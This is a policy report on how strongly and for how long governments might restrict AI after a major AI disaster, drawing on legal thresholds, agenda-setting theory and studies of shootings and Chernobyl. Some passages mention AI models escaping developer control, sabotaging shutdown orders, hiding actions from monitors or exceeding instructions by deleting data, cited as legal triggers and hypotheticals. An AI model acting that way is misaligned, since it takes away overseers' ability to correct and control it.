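# How strongly and for how long governments would react to a major AI disaster

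## What is being forecast

How governments would react to a major AI disaster is an open question in AI governance, the study of how laws and institutions can steer artificial intelligence. The question mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, which a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build at great expense. A company trains a model by adjusting its weights, a vast set of numbers, until the model performs well on a broad range of tasks. The company then offers the model to the public and to other businesses while working on the next one.

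Governments already regard these models as a possible source of catastrophe. Since 2023, California, New York, the European Union and China have all issued rules or official guidance on them, mostly about assessing risks, publishing safety plans and reporting incidents. Little of it limits how capable a model a company may build. Some people who fear a larger danger hope this would change after a "warning shot", an AI incident short of irreversible catastrophe that could persuade people to act against that danger.

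The forecast covers how much AI development governments would restrict, and for how long, if AI visibly caused a catastrophe. It also covers whether they would restrict building the most capable models or only using them.

### Scale, durability and target

A forecast has to answer those questions separately, because a reaction can be drastic in one respect and slight in another.

The scale of a reaction is how much activity a restriction stops or changes, and in how many countries. In early 2026, an open-source AI agent called OpenClaw spread through technology companies and local governments in China. An agent is a program that carries out tasks by itself, often with access to a user's files and accounts. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that central regulators moved quickly to restrict OpenClaw's deployment at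 state-owned enterprises and government agencies. The reaction was small in scale because it covered one product and one class of users in one country.

Durability is how long a restriction binds before governments lift or weaken it, or companies find a way around it. A restriction can lose force less visibly than through formal repeal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes two examples involving American limits on selling AI chips to China. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading maker of such chips, sell its H200 model to approved Chinese customers. Chinese AI developers could also rent computing power on restricted chips in data centres overseas, a loophole that the US Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. A forecast of "a two-year ban" is therefore incomplete unless it also covers how much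 the ban still prevents in its second year.

The target of a reaction is what it restricts, which may be frontier development, deployment, users, or infrastructure such as chips and data centres. Frontier development means training and improving the most capable models. Deployment means making a trained model available or using it in a product or service. A deployer is a company, agency or person that uses someone else's model. Legal definitions can be narrower. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), under which a developer deploys a frontier model when it lets an outside party use, change or copy the model, or build it into other software. The definition excludes giving a third party the model mainly for development or evaluation.

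A July 2026 draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), for example, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security restrict deployment in response to a serious incident. The Secretary could order a company to stop inference (running a trained model to produce answers), cut off its users, or shut the model down. Milder steps would include slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving customers to an earlier version. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and defying an order could cost it up to $20 million a day.

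The company would still keep its model, since the draft requires it to preserve the weights, and the listed powers do not include halting training. But the ordered action "may include" the listed measures, so an official might try to go further and leave a federal appeals court to decide whether that is allowed.

Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a restriction on frontier development in a social media post on 4 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress*, she wanted her party to begin the new Congress with "a pause on advanced AI development" and a ban on artificial superintelligence. Such a pause could stop work on new models while leaving every existing chatbot running. Her post did not include statutory text.

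Restrictions on deployment can still slow development. A company that loses its customers for a year has less money for training and a harder time with its investors. But a rich company might barely change its plans.

### Levers that could reach frontier development

The most direct action governments could take is to halt training runs, probably through a moratorium, a temporary official ban. Officials would need a way to decide which runs it covers. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original run and all later fine-tuning, and the state uses that threshold to decide which developers have duties under the law. A moratorium could ban runs above the same threshold, although it would miss a developer that reached the same capability with less computing.

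Licensing would require a company to get permission before it trains or releases a model. Democrats in Congress disagree about its form, and National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes proposals that range from technical standards to a federal charter like those banks hold. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator from Michigan, wants an independent agency with enforcement powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration. When a company needs the licence matters more than which agency issues it. Requiring one before training would give the government control over frontier development, while requiring one only before release would let the company keep building models and using them internally.

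Mandatory audits raise the same issue. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, has proposed independent audits before release. Representative Lori Trahan's reworking of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, would also cover development inside the laboratory. According to Lau and colleagues, it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement. Someone must have the authority to act on a bad audit result, and the authority now under discussion is often over deployment. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, for example, has called for government power to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models.

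Liability gives developers a financial reason to prevent harm. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would let people sue a developer under federal law when its AI system causes harm by doing something that would be unlawful if a person did it. A developer that expected large judgments might delay a model or spend more on safety, or it might buy insurance and carry on. The courts could take years to make the size of the risk clear.

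Finally, governments can limit the chips and data centres that training requires. Lau and colleagues report that one bill before Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would in its revised form permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. This would be a lasting restriction on frontier development in China, but it would not restrict American developers. Domestic limits on data centres would affect American companies, but their sponsors often have other aims. NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress* reports that Senator Chuck Schumer made rising electricity costs from data centres a priority for 2027. If Congress restricted data centres soon after an AI disaster, it would be hard to tell how much of the restriction was a reaction to the disaster.

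### What would count as a major disaster

Lawmakers have already used numerical thresholds to define catastrophic AI risk. California's SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. An earlier version set the human threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. New York's legislature also started with a figure of 100 in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to Kiowa County Press. Zhang and colleagues report that the text the governor signed in December 2025 is nearly identical to California's.

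China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, published by Xinhua as *中共中央 国务院印发《国家突发事件总体应急预案》*, sorts natural disasters, accidents and public health events into four grades, from "ordinary" to "particularly major". The State Council, or departments it chooses, sets the numerical criteria for the grades. The plan also lists AI security among the hazards that officials must monitor, alongside infectious disease and financial irregularities.

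A separate Chinese guide covers generative AI services. Its draft also had four levels, which Digital Policy Alert says depended on business losses, social harm and the effect on operations and data. The final version sorts incidents into ten categories, including data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025).

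| Text | People | Money | Further conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | A single incident, through one of three routes that the law lists |
| New York RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | At least $1 billion in damages | Large-scale weapons, or criminal acts by AI |
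| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 draft | At least 10 deaths | At least $100 million in economic damages | Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend, outside structured testing |
| China's National Emergency Response Plan | No figure in the plan | No figure in the plan | Grades depend on social harm and extent |
| "AI catastrophe" in Zhang and colleagues | At least dozens of casualties | Or billions of dollars | Consistent, in their view, with SB 53 and the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan |

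Dozens of deaths, or about a billion dollars in damage, is a reasonable lower limit for a "major" disaster. An event can meet one of these thresholds without meeting the other. An outage that grounded aircraft for a week, for example, might cost billions of dollars and kill nobody. It might also fall outside California's definition, which covers damage to or loss of property, whereas the kill-switch draft uses the broader phrase "economic damages".

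Crossing one of these thresholds does not automatically trigger a halt under SB 53. The developer must report harm from a catastrophic risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The kill-switch draft does provide for orders to halt, and some of its triggers require no deaths or damage, such as a model sabotaging a lawful shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from a monitoring system.

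### Five kinds of incident

Two disasters with the same death toll could lead to quite different laws, depending on what went wrong. Five kinds of incident recur in the evidence:

- Misuse by an outsider. Someone with no role in building the model uses it to do harm, for instance to make a biological weapon or attack a computer network.
- A deployer's error. A hospital, bank or government agency gives a model a task that it handles badly, or sets it up wrongly, and other people suffer for it.
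- A product harming its users. The harm falls on the people who use the product its maker offers them, as when a chatbot encourages someone to self-harm.
- A model acting beyond its instructions. An agent does something that neither its developer nor its user asked for. China's national computer emergency team warned of a minor form of this when it cautioned that OpenClaw could misunderstand a user's intentions and delete emails or core production data.
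- An infrastructure failure of disputed cause. Power, payments or air traffic stop, and people disagree about whether AI had anything to do with it. The outages of November 2026, which affected Microsoft and the Federal Aviation Administration among others, fit here: the Trump administration insisted that they were not linked, as Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, reports.

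Real incidents will not always fit one of these. A Chinese government vulnerability database warned that OpenClaw might carry out unauthorised operations because of misleading instructions, configuration defects or malicious takeover. Investigators looking at the same wiped server could blame the model, the company that installed it or a criminal. Attribution is the public and official judgement of what caused a harm and who is to blame. It directly affects the forecast, because a legislature that blames a careless hospital has an obvious reason to regulate hospitals but much less reason to stop a training run in San Francisco.

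Existing definitions cover some kinds of incident more clearly than others. The three routes in SB 53 are expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight; and a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. A hospital's fatal mistake with a model would probably fit none of them, however many patients died. The kill-switch draft would cover that mistake more easily, because its definition depends on unintended conduct, but it less clearly covers a customer who deliberately uses a model to kill. It also excludes structured testing, which leaves room for dispute over any agent that escapes from a company's own test and does damage outside.

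### Why the evidence is indirect

There is no record of a frontier model clearly causing a disaster with mass casualties, so forecasters have no past cases from which to calculate a rate. Zhang and colleagues call catastrophic risks from AI "novel and unprecedented". Forecasters have to rely instead on evidence about partly similar events. Policy theorists have studied how sudden disasters ("focusing events") move an issue up the agenda, and political scientists have measured reactions across many events. This work is more useful for predicting whether governments would act than for predicting what they would do to the AI industry.

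Histories of nuclear power, aviation, oil drilling, pathogen research and spaceflight show how long real restrictions lasted, but those industries had different rivals, products and regulators from AI's. Stock prices after corporate disasters reflect what investors expected for the company at fault and its competitors. Experiments and polls can vary the cause of an imagined AI accident and measure whom people blame, but respondents give up nothing by answering, and their answers don't bind any government. The response to actual AI harms from 2023 to 2026 is the closest match in subject matter, but those harms were far smaller than the disaster in question. Forecasts and formal models address the future event directly, but they can be no better than their assumptions, which come from the other kinds of evidence.

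### The political setting in December 2026

The American government would be divided if a disaster happened in the next two years. President Trump has declared himself "100% in favor of Super Intelligence", his administration's term for AI, and has repeatedly opposed mandatory federal restrictions. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027 and plan many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026). By Lau and colleagues' count, they will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. That is short of the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster and the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto, limits that Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms, Or "What Divided Government Changes For Companies"* (2026) stresses. If Trump vetoed a bill restricting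 AI and all senators voted, an override would need at least 11 Republican senators.

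## What policy theory says about disasters

Political scientists have tried since the 1980s to explain why some disasters lead to new laws while others lead only to hearings and speeches. Much of this work starts from John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises his model as three streams of activity in and around government.

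### From event to law

The problem stream holds the conditions that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream holds proposed solutions. The politics stream covers which party governs, what interest groups want, and the national mood as elected officials perceive it. When these streams join, they open a policy window, a limited period in which a previously blocked law can pass.

Statistics and programme evaluations can bring a problem to officials' attention, but Kingdon thought problems often need "a little push". A disaster can provide that push. Suppose an AI agent disables a hospital network and sixty patients die. The deaths would draw officials' attention to AI safety within hours. Legislators would then look for something to propose, and a bill that already exists would have a large advantage because attention may not last long enough to draft a new one. The bill would still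 need enough votes to pass and, in the United States, either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. If it lacked that support when attention faded, its supporters would have to wait for another event.

Most of the American bills in circulation would not restrict training. A policy window that opened in early 2027 would therefore favour restrictions on deployment over a halt to frontier development, unless somebody had drafted a workable moratorium by then.

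Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis, a powerful symbol or even a policymaker's personal experience. The political scientist Thomas Birkland made it narrower and easier to measure. Birkland (1997), in *After Disaster*, studied earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. His definition of a potential focusing event, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, has several parts:

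- It is sudden and relatively rare.
- People can reasonably define it as harmful, or as revealing the possibility of future harm.
- The actual or potential harm falls, or could fall, mainly on a definable place or "community of interest".
- Policymakers and the public learn of it "virtually simultaneously".

Simultaneous discovery matters because it leaves a company or ministry little time to settle on its own account of what happened. Many AI incidents might not meet this criterion, because a developer can often see from its own logs that a model has misbehaved before anyone outside knows. Birkland calls focusing events "potential" because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will attract.

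Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, found that most focusing events change the dominant issues in their field, and that interest groups often try to expand the issue or contain it. After the hospital deaths, a group that wants limits on frontier development would try to expand the issue by arguing that the failure could recur wherever companies use similar models. The developer would have reason to contain it by blaming the hospital's settings. It might also call the failure unforeseeable, which, as DeLeo and colleagues explain, shifts the blame from human failings to chance.

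Public attention to a disaster does not guarantee policy change. School shootings in the United States regularly dominate the political agenda but seldom change policy, which DeLeo and colleagues attribute partly to rival advocates flooding the debate with their own versions of the problem. An AI disaster could lead to the same kind of dispute, because advocates could use the same incident to argue for hospital regulation, cybersecurity spending, developer liability or a moratorium.

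### Exxon Valdez and Three Mile Island

In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground off Alaska and spilled millions of gallons of crude oil. Congress had failed for fourteen years to agree on oil-spill clean-up legislation. Birkland credits public outrage over the highly visible damage with ending the deadlock, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990. In Kingdon's terms, the policy stream already contained proposals from fourteen years of debate, and the spill prompted Congress to act.

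The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979 also frightened the country, but Birkland judges that its results were less concrete. Nuclear power was already a highly polarised subject. Both sides had organisations and settled positions, and they used the accident to argue for them. The American nuclear industry stalled in the following years, but the accident was only part of the reason.

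These cases differ in both visibility and polarisation, so they cannot show which mattered more. An AI disaster could combine the two differently. A week of televised hospital deaths would be as visible as oil on a beach, while data theft or a corrupted financial database would leave little to film. American AI policy in December 2026 looks closer to nuclear power in its polarisation, given the split between the president and the incoming Congress.

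The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the *Exxon Valdez* spill, substantially changed how the United States prevents and responds to spills, but even this law let companies go on producing and shipping oil. An equally successful AI law might make companies test and monitor their models more carefully without stopping them from training larger ones.

### Whether a reaction lasts

Theorists disagree more about how long reactions last. The pessimistic view goes back to the economist Anthony Downs, whose *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972) described an "issue-attention cycle" of five stages. In the pre-problem stage, some experts may be alarmed but the public has not noticed. A dramatic series of events then alarms the public, but people are euphorically confident that society can solve the problem quickly. Next, they gradually realise that a solution would cost a great deal and require sacrifices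 from those who benefit from the status quo. Interest then declines through discouragement, anxiety or boredom, usually while another issue is arriving. In the final stage, attention returns only now and then.

Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the issue-attention cycle if most people did not suffer from it, if its causes greatly benefited a majority or a powerful minority, and if it was no longer exciting to watch. An AI disaster could meet all three conditions within months. The victims would be a small share of the population, many voters and businesses would still be using AI, and the dramatic pictures would stop.

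But Downs wrote that institutions and programmes created at the height of public concern "almost always persist". Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea using 2,071 cases between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Activity then fell, but in five areas they compared, it stayed on average 66% above its pre-peak level.

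That average covers large differences between policy areas. In welfare, the number of changes rose from roughly nine per decade before the peak in the 1960s to 25 afterwards. In transport, it rose from about 20 per decade to 22, but the later period lasted more than 12 years. A count of reorganisations also doesn't measure how strictly an agency regulates.

Peters and Hogwood noticed that Downs did not make clear whether people realise the cost before or after the government acts. The order matters for any AI restriction. If a law passes while the public is still alarmed, it has an agency, a budget and staff by the time people realise the cost, and opponents have to undo all of that. If people realise the cost first, the law may never pass. A moratorium adopted within weeks of a disaster would therefore have a better chance of surviving than one that Congress debated for a year, even if the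 slower law were better written.

In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs gave the best-known argument that governments keep some of the powers they gain in a crisis. The American government expanded its powers sharply during the two world wars and the Great Depression, gave up some of them afterwards, and never returned to its earlier size. The Independent Institute, a think tank that shares his dislike of large government, summarises this "ratchet effect" as "two steps forward, one step back". Econlib extends the pattern to surveillance after the September 11 attacks and to the Dodd-Frank law after the financial crisis.

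For this forecast, it is more useful to know which measures outlasted each crisis than how much government grew. In April 1943 President Roosevelt brought nearly all wages and prices under federal control for the rest of the war. According to the Independent Institute, the government quickly dismantled much of this control system when the war ended, but kept an effective income tax, veterans' benefits, foreign aid and government-financed factories. The powers it gave up were largely direct controls over private firms, while much of what it kept had beneficiaries who would defend it. If the same pattern held after an AI disaster, a moratorium on training runs would be among the first measures to end, because it resembles price controls more than veterans' benefits. A new AI agency, reporting duties and research budgets would be more likely to last.

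Even a power that lapses can leave a precedent. President Hoover modelled the Reconstruction Finance Corporation of the 1930s on the War Finance Corporation of the First World War. Similarly, a short AI moratorium could make a later one easier to impose by leaving behind definitions, legal arguments and officials who had enforced it.

Higgs also argued that a severe crisis changes little unless the people in power believe in the proposed remedy. In the depression of 1893 to 1896, unemployment reached 18% and jobless men marched on Washington, but President Grover Cleveland refused federal relief because he thought the Constitution left such matters to local governments and charity.

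Political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones describe a different pattern, "punctuated equilibrium", in which "peaceful incrementalism and jarring change" are both part of the same policy process. A small circle of specialists, officials and companies usually manages an issue with modest adjustments. Occasionally the issue draws wider political attention, policy changes sharply, and a new arrangement takes hold. An AI restriction adopted then could last for decades because few people were paying enough attention to change it. It could also weaken quietly if the regulated companies were the ones still paying attention.

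These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because they describe different things. Downs mainly describes public attention, which fades. Peters and Hogwood count organisations, which tend to last or be replaced by successors. Higgs includes taxes, laws and beliefs about what government may do. None of them shows that a costly ban on a profitable activity persists after the public loses interest, as a lasting limit on frontier AI development would have to.

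Even if a law survives, officials may have learned little from the disaster. Birkland, in his later work, and DeLeo and colleagues warn that passing a law does not show that a government has learned. Many laws passed after disasters only give existing institutions more money. Governments can learn narrowly, by adjusting the tools they already use, or more deeply, by changing their view of the problem. After an AI disaster, narrow learning might mean stricter audits before release. Officials would probably restrict frontier development only if they came to see building the models as the danger.

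### Overreaction

Governments could also do far more than the danger warrants. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, start with the availability heuristic, which is people's tendency to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind. One vivid disaster therefore makes another seem probable. People who know little about the risk then adopt what others seem to believe, and people with doubts keep quiet to avoid disapproval. Each public expression of alarm makes the alarm more plausible to the next person, until a large majority seems to agree.

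Activists, companies and officials can all try to start such a cascade. Kuran and Sunstein think these campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, but sometimes do great harm. They also say a mistaken belief "may last indefinitely", which fits badly with Downs's view that the public soon gets bored. To protect civil servants from sudden public demands, they propose safeguards including cost-benefit analysis and scientific peer review. These procedures would slow an emergency AI law whether or not it was justified.

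Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2011), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, describe experiments in which people ignored probability. When researchers vividly described cancer from arsenic in drinking water, people would pay the same amount to eliminate the risk even when it was ten times higher. People also demanded the same payment to accept a 1% chance of a painful but harmless electric shock as to accept a certain one. Sunstein and Zeckhauser argue that governments, under public pressure, make similar mistakes. If so, the scale of a government's reaction to an AI disaster might depend more on how frightening the disaster was than on the chance of another one.

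Moshe Maor, a political scientist, defines policy overreaction as policy that imposes social costs without offsetting benefits, and he counts perceived costs and benefits as well as objective ones. People would disagree strongly about whether a two-year moratorium met that definition, since its main benefit would be preventing a catastrophe. Perceptions would still affect how long the moratorium lasted. Each month without an incident would make the benefit harder to see, while companies could point to delayed products and lost investment.

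### Slow and diffuse harms

COVID-19 killed millions of people but fitted Birkland's definition of a focusing event poorly. DeLeo and colleagues judged it rare and harmful but not sudden, because Chinese officials had reported a cluster of infections by 31 December 2019 and the first American case came three weeks later. It was also global rather than concentrated in one area, and American health officials knew of it before the general public did.

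The pandemic dominated attention anyway. The researchers compared disease outbreaks with mentions in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* over 103 quarters from 1995, and COVID-19 had by far the largest effect on mentions in both. Congress passed eleven laws related to the pandemic between March and August 2020. One of them, an $8.3 billion emergency package, became law in March, two days after its introduction, and the $2 trillion CARES Act followed later that month.

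Almost all of this legislation paid for relief, testing and treatment, or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. The researchers judged that none of it changed institutions to prevent another pandemic. They thought deeper reform was likely once the emergency receded, and they argued that a long crisis can open several windows for policy change, but their data stopped in 2020.

A long AI disaster could follow the same course. If a malicious AI agent kept spreading through computer networks for six months, legislators might spend most of that time restoring services and compensating victims. If someone used an AI model to design a pathogen, the public would first see an epidemic. Investigators might need months to establish that AI had contributed, and by then governments would have built their response around disease control.

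Harms that build up case by case, such as a chatbot contributing to one suicide at a time, may never produce a focusing event in Birkland's sense, because no single event draws everyone's attention. DeLeo and colleagues argue that fast-growing case counts can nevertheless have much the same effect as a sudden event. They also cite research finding that policy windows tend to open after repeated experience of a problem, and seldom after a single event. On that evidence, a disaster that followed several smaller incidents of the same kind would be more likely to change the law than an equally deadly one without precedent.

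Repetition might instead wear the public out. *Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing*, a 2026 paper, compared Google searches for six hurricanes before COVID-19, six during it and six after it. It reports significantly less public attention both during and after the pandemic, and suggests that information overload, misinformation and political polarisation have weakened the power of such events. Six storms per period is a small sample, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate numbing from other changes over the same years. Hurricanes are also more familiar than an AI disaster would be. The result is a reason to doubt that an AI disaster would draw as much attention as older disasters did, but it is weak evidence about legislation.

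### Conditions for a strong and lasting reaction

Together, the theories imply that a disaster would lead to restrictions on frontier AI development only under demanding conditions. The disaster would have to be sudden and visible, and people would have to blame the model's capabilities more than a careless customer. A bill would have to be ready, and either the president would have to accept it or Congress would have to be able to override his veto. The bill would also have to pass before its cost became the main subject of debate.

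The restriction would also need defenders in order to last. A moratorium alone has few natural defenders, because the people it protects cannot know who they are. A licensing agency would have staff, and auditors and insurers might come to depend on its rules. Licensing could therefore last longer than a moratorium, while permitting much more development.

These conditions cannot tell us the probability that a government will act. DeLeo and colleagues accept that no one can know an event's focusing power in advance, and analysts often identify a policy window only because a law passed. It is therefore easier to explain the Oil Pollution Act afterwards than to predict whether Congress will act after the next disaster. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, a review of the research on focusing events, describes the concept as still "underdeveloped". Most of the cases behind it are also American,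 and a model built around elections, interest groups and Congress is a poor guide to what the Chinese government would do.

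## Statistical studies of political reaction across many events

Statistical studies include disasters after which nothing changed, while case histories tend to feature those that led to famous laws. The most relevant studies cover mass shootings, natural disasters and nuclear accidents.

### Gun laws after mass shootings

Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2019), in *The Impact of Mass Shootings on Gun Policy*, studied 169 mass shootings in the United States between 1989 and 2014. Each killed at least four people and had no link to gangs, drugs or other crime. They compared the change in a state's gun legislation after a shooting with the change in other states over the same period. The timing of a shooting is close to random, so a difference between these changes is probably an effect of the shooting.

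State legislators introduced about 15% more gun bills in the year after a mass shooting, and each additional death added about 2.3%. One death in a mass shooting prompted roughly as many bills as 125 deaths in ordinary gun homicides. If AI harms worked the same way, sixty deaths in one incident would lead legislators to introduce far more bills than sixty separate deaths over a year.

But most bills fail. The data cover 20,409 bills and 3,199 laws in fifty states over 25 years, or about 16 bills and 2.6 laws per state per year. A 15% rise in bills therefore means about 2.4 extra bills. If those passed at the usual rate of roughly one in six, each shooting would produce about 0.4 extra laws. The estimated rise in laws is 9%, or about 0.2 extra laws, and is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. On that estimate, a state would pass one extra gun law for every four or five shootings.

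The additional law might loosen gun control. In states with Republican-controlled legislatures, the number of laws loosening restrictions more than doubled in the year after a shooting. Florida, for example, let teachers carry guns in schools after the shooting at Marjory Stoneman Douglas High School. Under Democratic control, neither bills nor laws rose by a statistically significant amount. An AI disaster could have similarly mixed results. A legislature friendly to AI companies might fund AI-based defences or protect developers from lawsuits, either of which would raise a simple count of "AI laws".

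After shootings that killed ten or more people, however, both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed significantly more laws tightening gun control. This suggests that reactions to small AI incidents could be a poor guide to the reaction to a large one. But the finding is fragile because it comes from only 11 combinations of state and year.

The study has two other weaknesses. The people hired to classify the laws agreed on a clear direction, tighter or looser, for only 37% of them. The method also misses any national reaction, because a federal law would affect the comparison states too. This is a serious gap for AI, since a lasting limit on frontier development would probably need national legislation. The politics of gun control may also have changed since 2014. Poliquin told UCLA Anderson Review that he expects gun-control advocates to be better organised and readier with specific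 policies than before.

### News coverage, experts and voters

Some disasters get a weaker response because the public is watching something else. *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) examined 5,212 natural disasters abroad from 1968 to 2002 and recorded whether the American government sent relief. Severe disasters attract both more coverage and more aid, so a simple comparison cannot isolate the effect of coverage. The researchers therefore looked at disasters that happened to coincide with other big stories, such as the Olympic Games, which do not affect how much help disaster victims need.

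A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to appear on American network news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. Among disasters that were only just newsworthy, coverage raised the chance of relief by about 68 points, with a wide margin of error. The average effect across all disasters was probably no more than 16 points. Eisensee and Strömberg note that the 2004 Indian Ocean earthquake would have received relief even without news coverage.

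An AI disaster with hundreds of deaths would make the news whatever else was happening. Competing stories matter more for warning shots, which could pass almost unnoticed during an election or a war. Approving disaster relief was also easier than regulating an industry, because an ambassador could release the first $25,000 without asking Congress.

The kind of disaster also affects coverage. The same researchers estimated that a drought had to kill 40,000 times as many people as a volcano to have the same chance of appearing on American television. Fetzer and Garg (2025) studied 135 million articles from 123 countries and found that foreign media gave more attention to earthquakes, accidents and wildfires than to floods and droughts, and that coverage rose with the number of deaths. An AI disaster that looked like an accident might therefore get attention in many countries, while one that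 slowly damaged a financial system might get little abroad.

Attention in Congress also depends on who is ready to use the event. Birkland's *After Disaster* modelled congressional attention to earthquakes and hurricanes, using the harm they did and the groups active on each hazard. Seismologists and engineers organised to press for earthquake safety. Hurricanes had no equally strong group, and Congress talked more about relief. AI looks more like earthquakes, because many researchers already argue publicly for preventive rules. However, the model does not cover what Congress enacts.

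Voters give politicians little reason to choose prevention. Healy and Malhotra's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009) compared disaster spending with American election returns and found that voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending but not for preparedness spending. Yet a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of future damage, according to the paper's abstract as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021). Limits on frontier development would also be prevention, but voters might give more credit for them because a law passed weeks after a disaster is more visible than a line in a budget.

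### Nuclear construction after Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and spread radioactive material across much of Europe. The aftermath is especially relevant to frontier AI development because countries had to decide mainly whether to go on building new reactors, as well as whether to keep using old ones.

*The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024, preliminary draft) covers the 34 countries that have ever had a nuclear plant. It compares the yearly change in each country's number of operating reactors before and after the accident, separately for the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and the other 19. The table gives the estimated change in net reactor growth, in reactors per country per year.

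| What the estimate adjusts for | All countries | Democracies | Other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed differences between countries | −0.30 | −0.70 | 0.01 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| The same, plus income per person | −0.68 | −1.19 | −0.28 |
| Fixed differences, plus each country's own trend | −0.61 | −1.01 | −0.30 |

Makarin and colleagues describe the decline as immediate and permanent. The average democracy in their sample had been adding about one reactor a year. That rate fell at once to less than one every two years, and later to almost none. They multiply the smallest worldwide estimate by 34 countries and 38 years to calculate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer reactors than it would have had, which is more than the 363 operating in 1985.

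That total is probably too high. The accident reached every country in the same year, so there is no unaffected group to compare with, and the calculation counts anything else that changed in the mid-1980s as an effect of Chernobyl. It also assumes that a boom would have lasted another four decades. The total also depends on the method used, since the other two worldwide estimates in the table would give roughly 790 and 880 missing reactors.

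Timing is a further problem, because reactors take years to build and one that opened in 1987 had been approved well before Chernobyl. Csereklyei (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy*, notes that construction starts worldwide had been falling significantly since 1977, when high interest rates and weak demand for electricity were already hurting the industry. In the United States, no new construction began for about thirty years after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The number of American reactors kept rising until the mid-1980s because companies were finishing earlier projects. Makarin and colleagues extend that rise to estimate a shortfall of 173 American reactors, but Chernobyl cannot have caused most of it, because new projects had stopped seven years earlier.

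Chernobyl could still have slowed projects that were under way. *The Political Economic Effect of Chernobyl on Nuclear Energy Investment*, an earlier version of the study, attributes the slowdown to longer construction delays in democracies. Regulators there often changed requirements during construction, and citizens could protest after a plant was approved. A government could similarly slow frontier AI development through longer reviews and changing conditions, without declaring a moratorium.

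Democracy may not fully explain the large gap between democracies and other countries. The democracies were also richer and already had 294 of the 363 reactors, so they had more growth to lose. Several of the "other" countries, including Ukraine and Lithuania, were part of the Soviet Union in 1985. It would be risky to conclude from this comparison that China would barely react to an AI disaster.

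### Where the effect faded

*Measuring the impact of nuclear accidents on energy policy* (Csereklyei, 2014) uses the capacity of the reactors that countries started to build each year, a measure closer to the decision itself. The data cover 31 countries from 1965 to 2009 and three serious accidents: Lucens in Switzerland in 1969, Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. Only Chernobyl reduced construction starts worldwide. Three Mile Island had a lasting effect in the United States, although it caused no known deaths.

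She also found that Chernobyl's effect wore off in some regions after ten to thirty years. The thirty-year figure is uncertain because her data end 23 years after the accident. Even so, her finding suggests that the effect was not "permanent" everywhere. Makarin and colleagues estimate one average effect for all the years after 1986, which cannot show whether particular countries recovered.

Countries also reacted differently to Chernobyl. Italy held a referendum in 1987 and shut all four of its plants. Finland halted new construction but had begun building another reactor by 2005. Sweden had already voted to phase out nuclear power after Three Mile Island, and its government did not speed up the phase-out after Chernobyl despite intense public pressure. *The electoral consequences of environmental accidents* (Mehic 2023) found that Swedish voters in areas with more contamination from the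 fallout were more likely to support the Green Party, after adjusting for earlier views on nuclear power.

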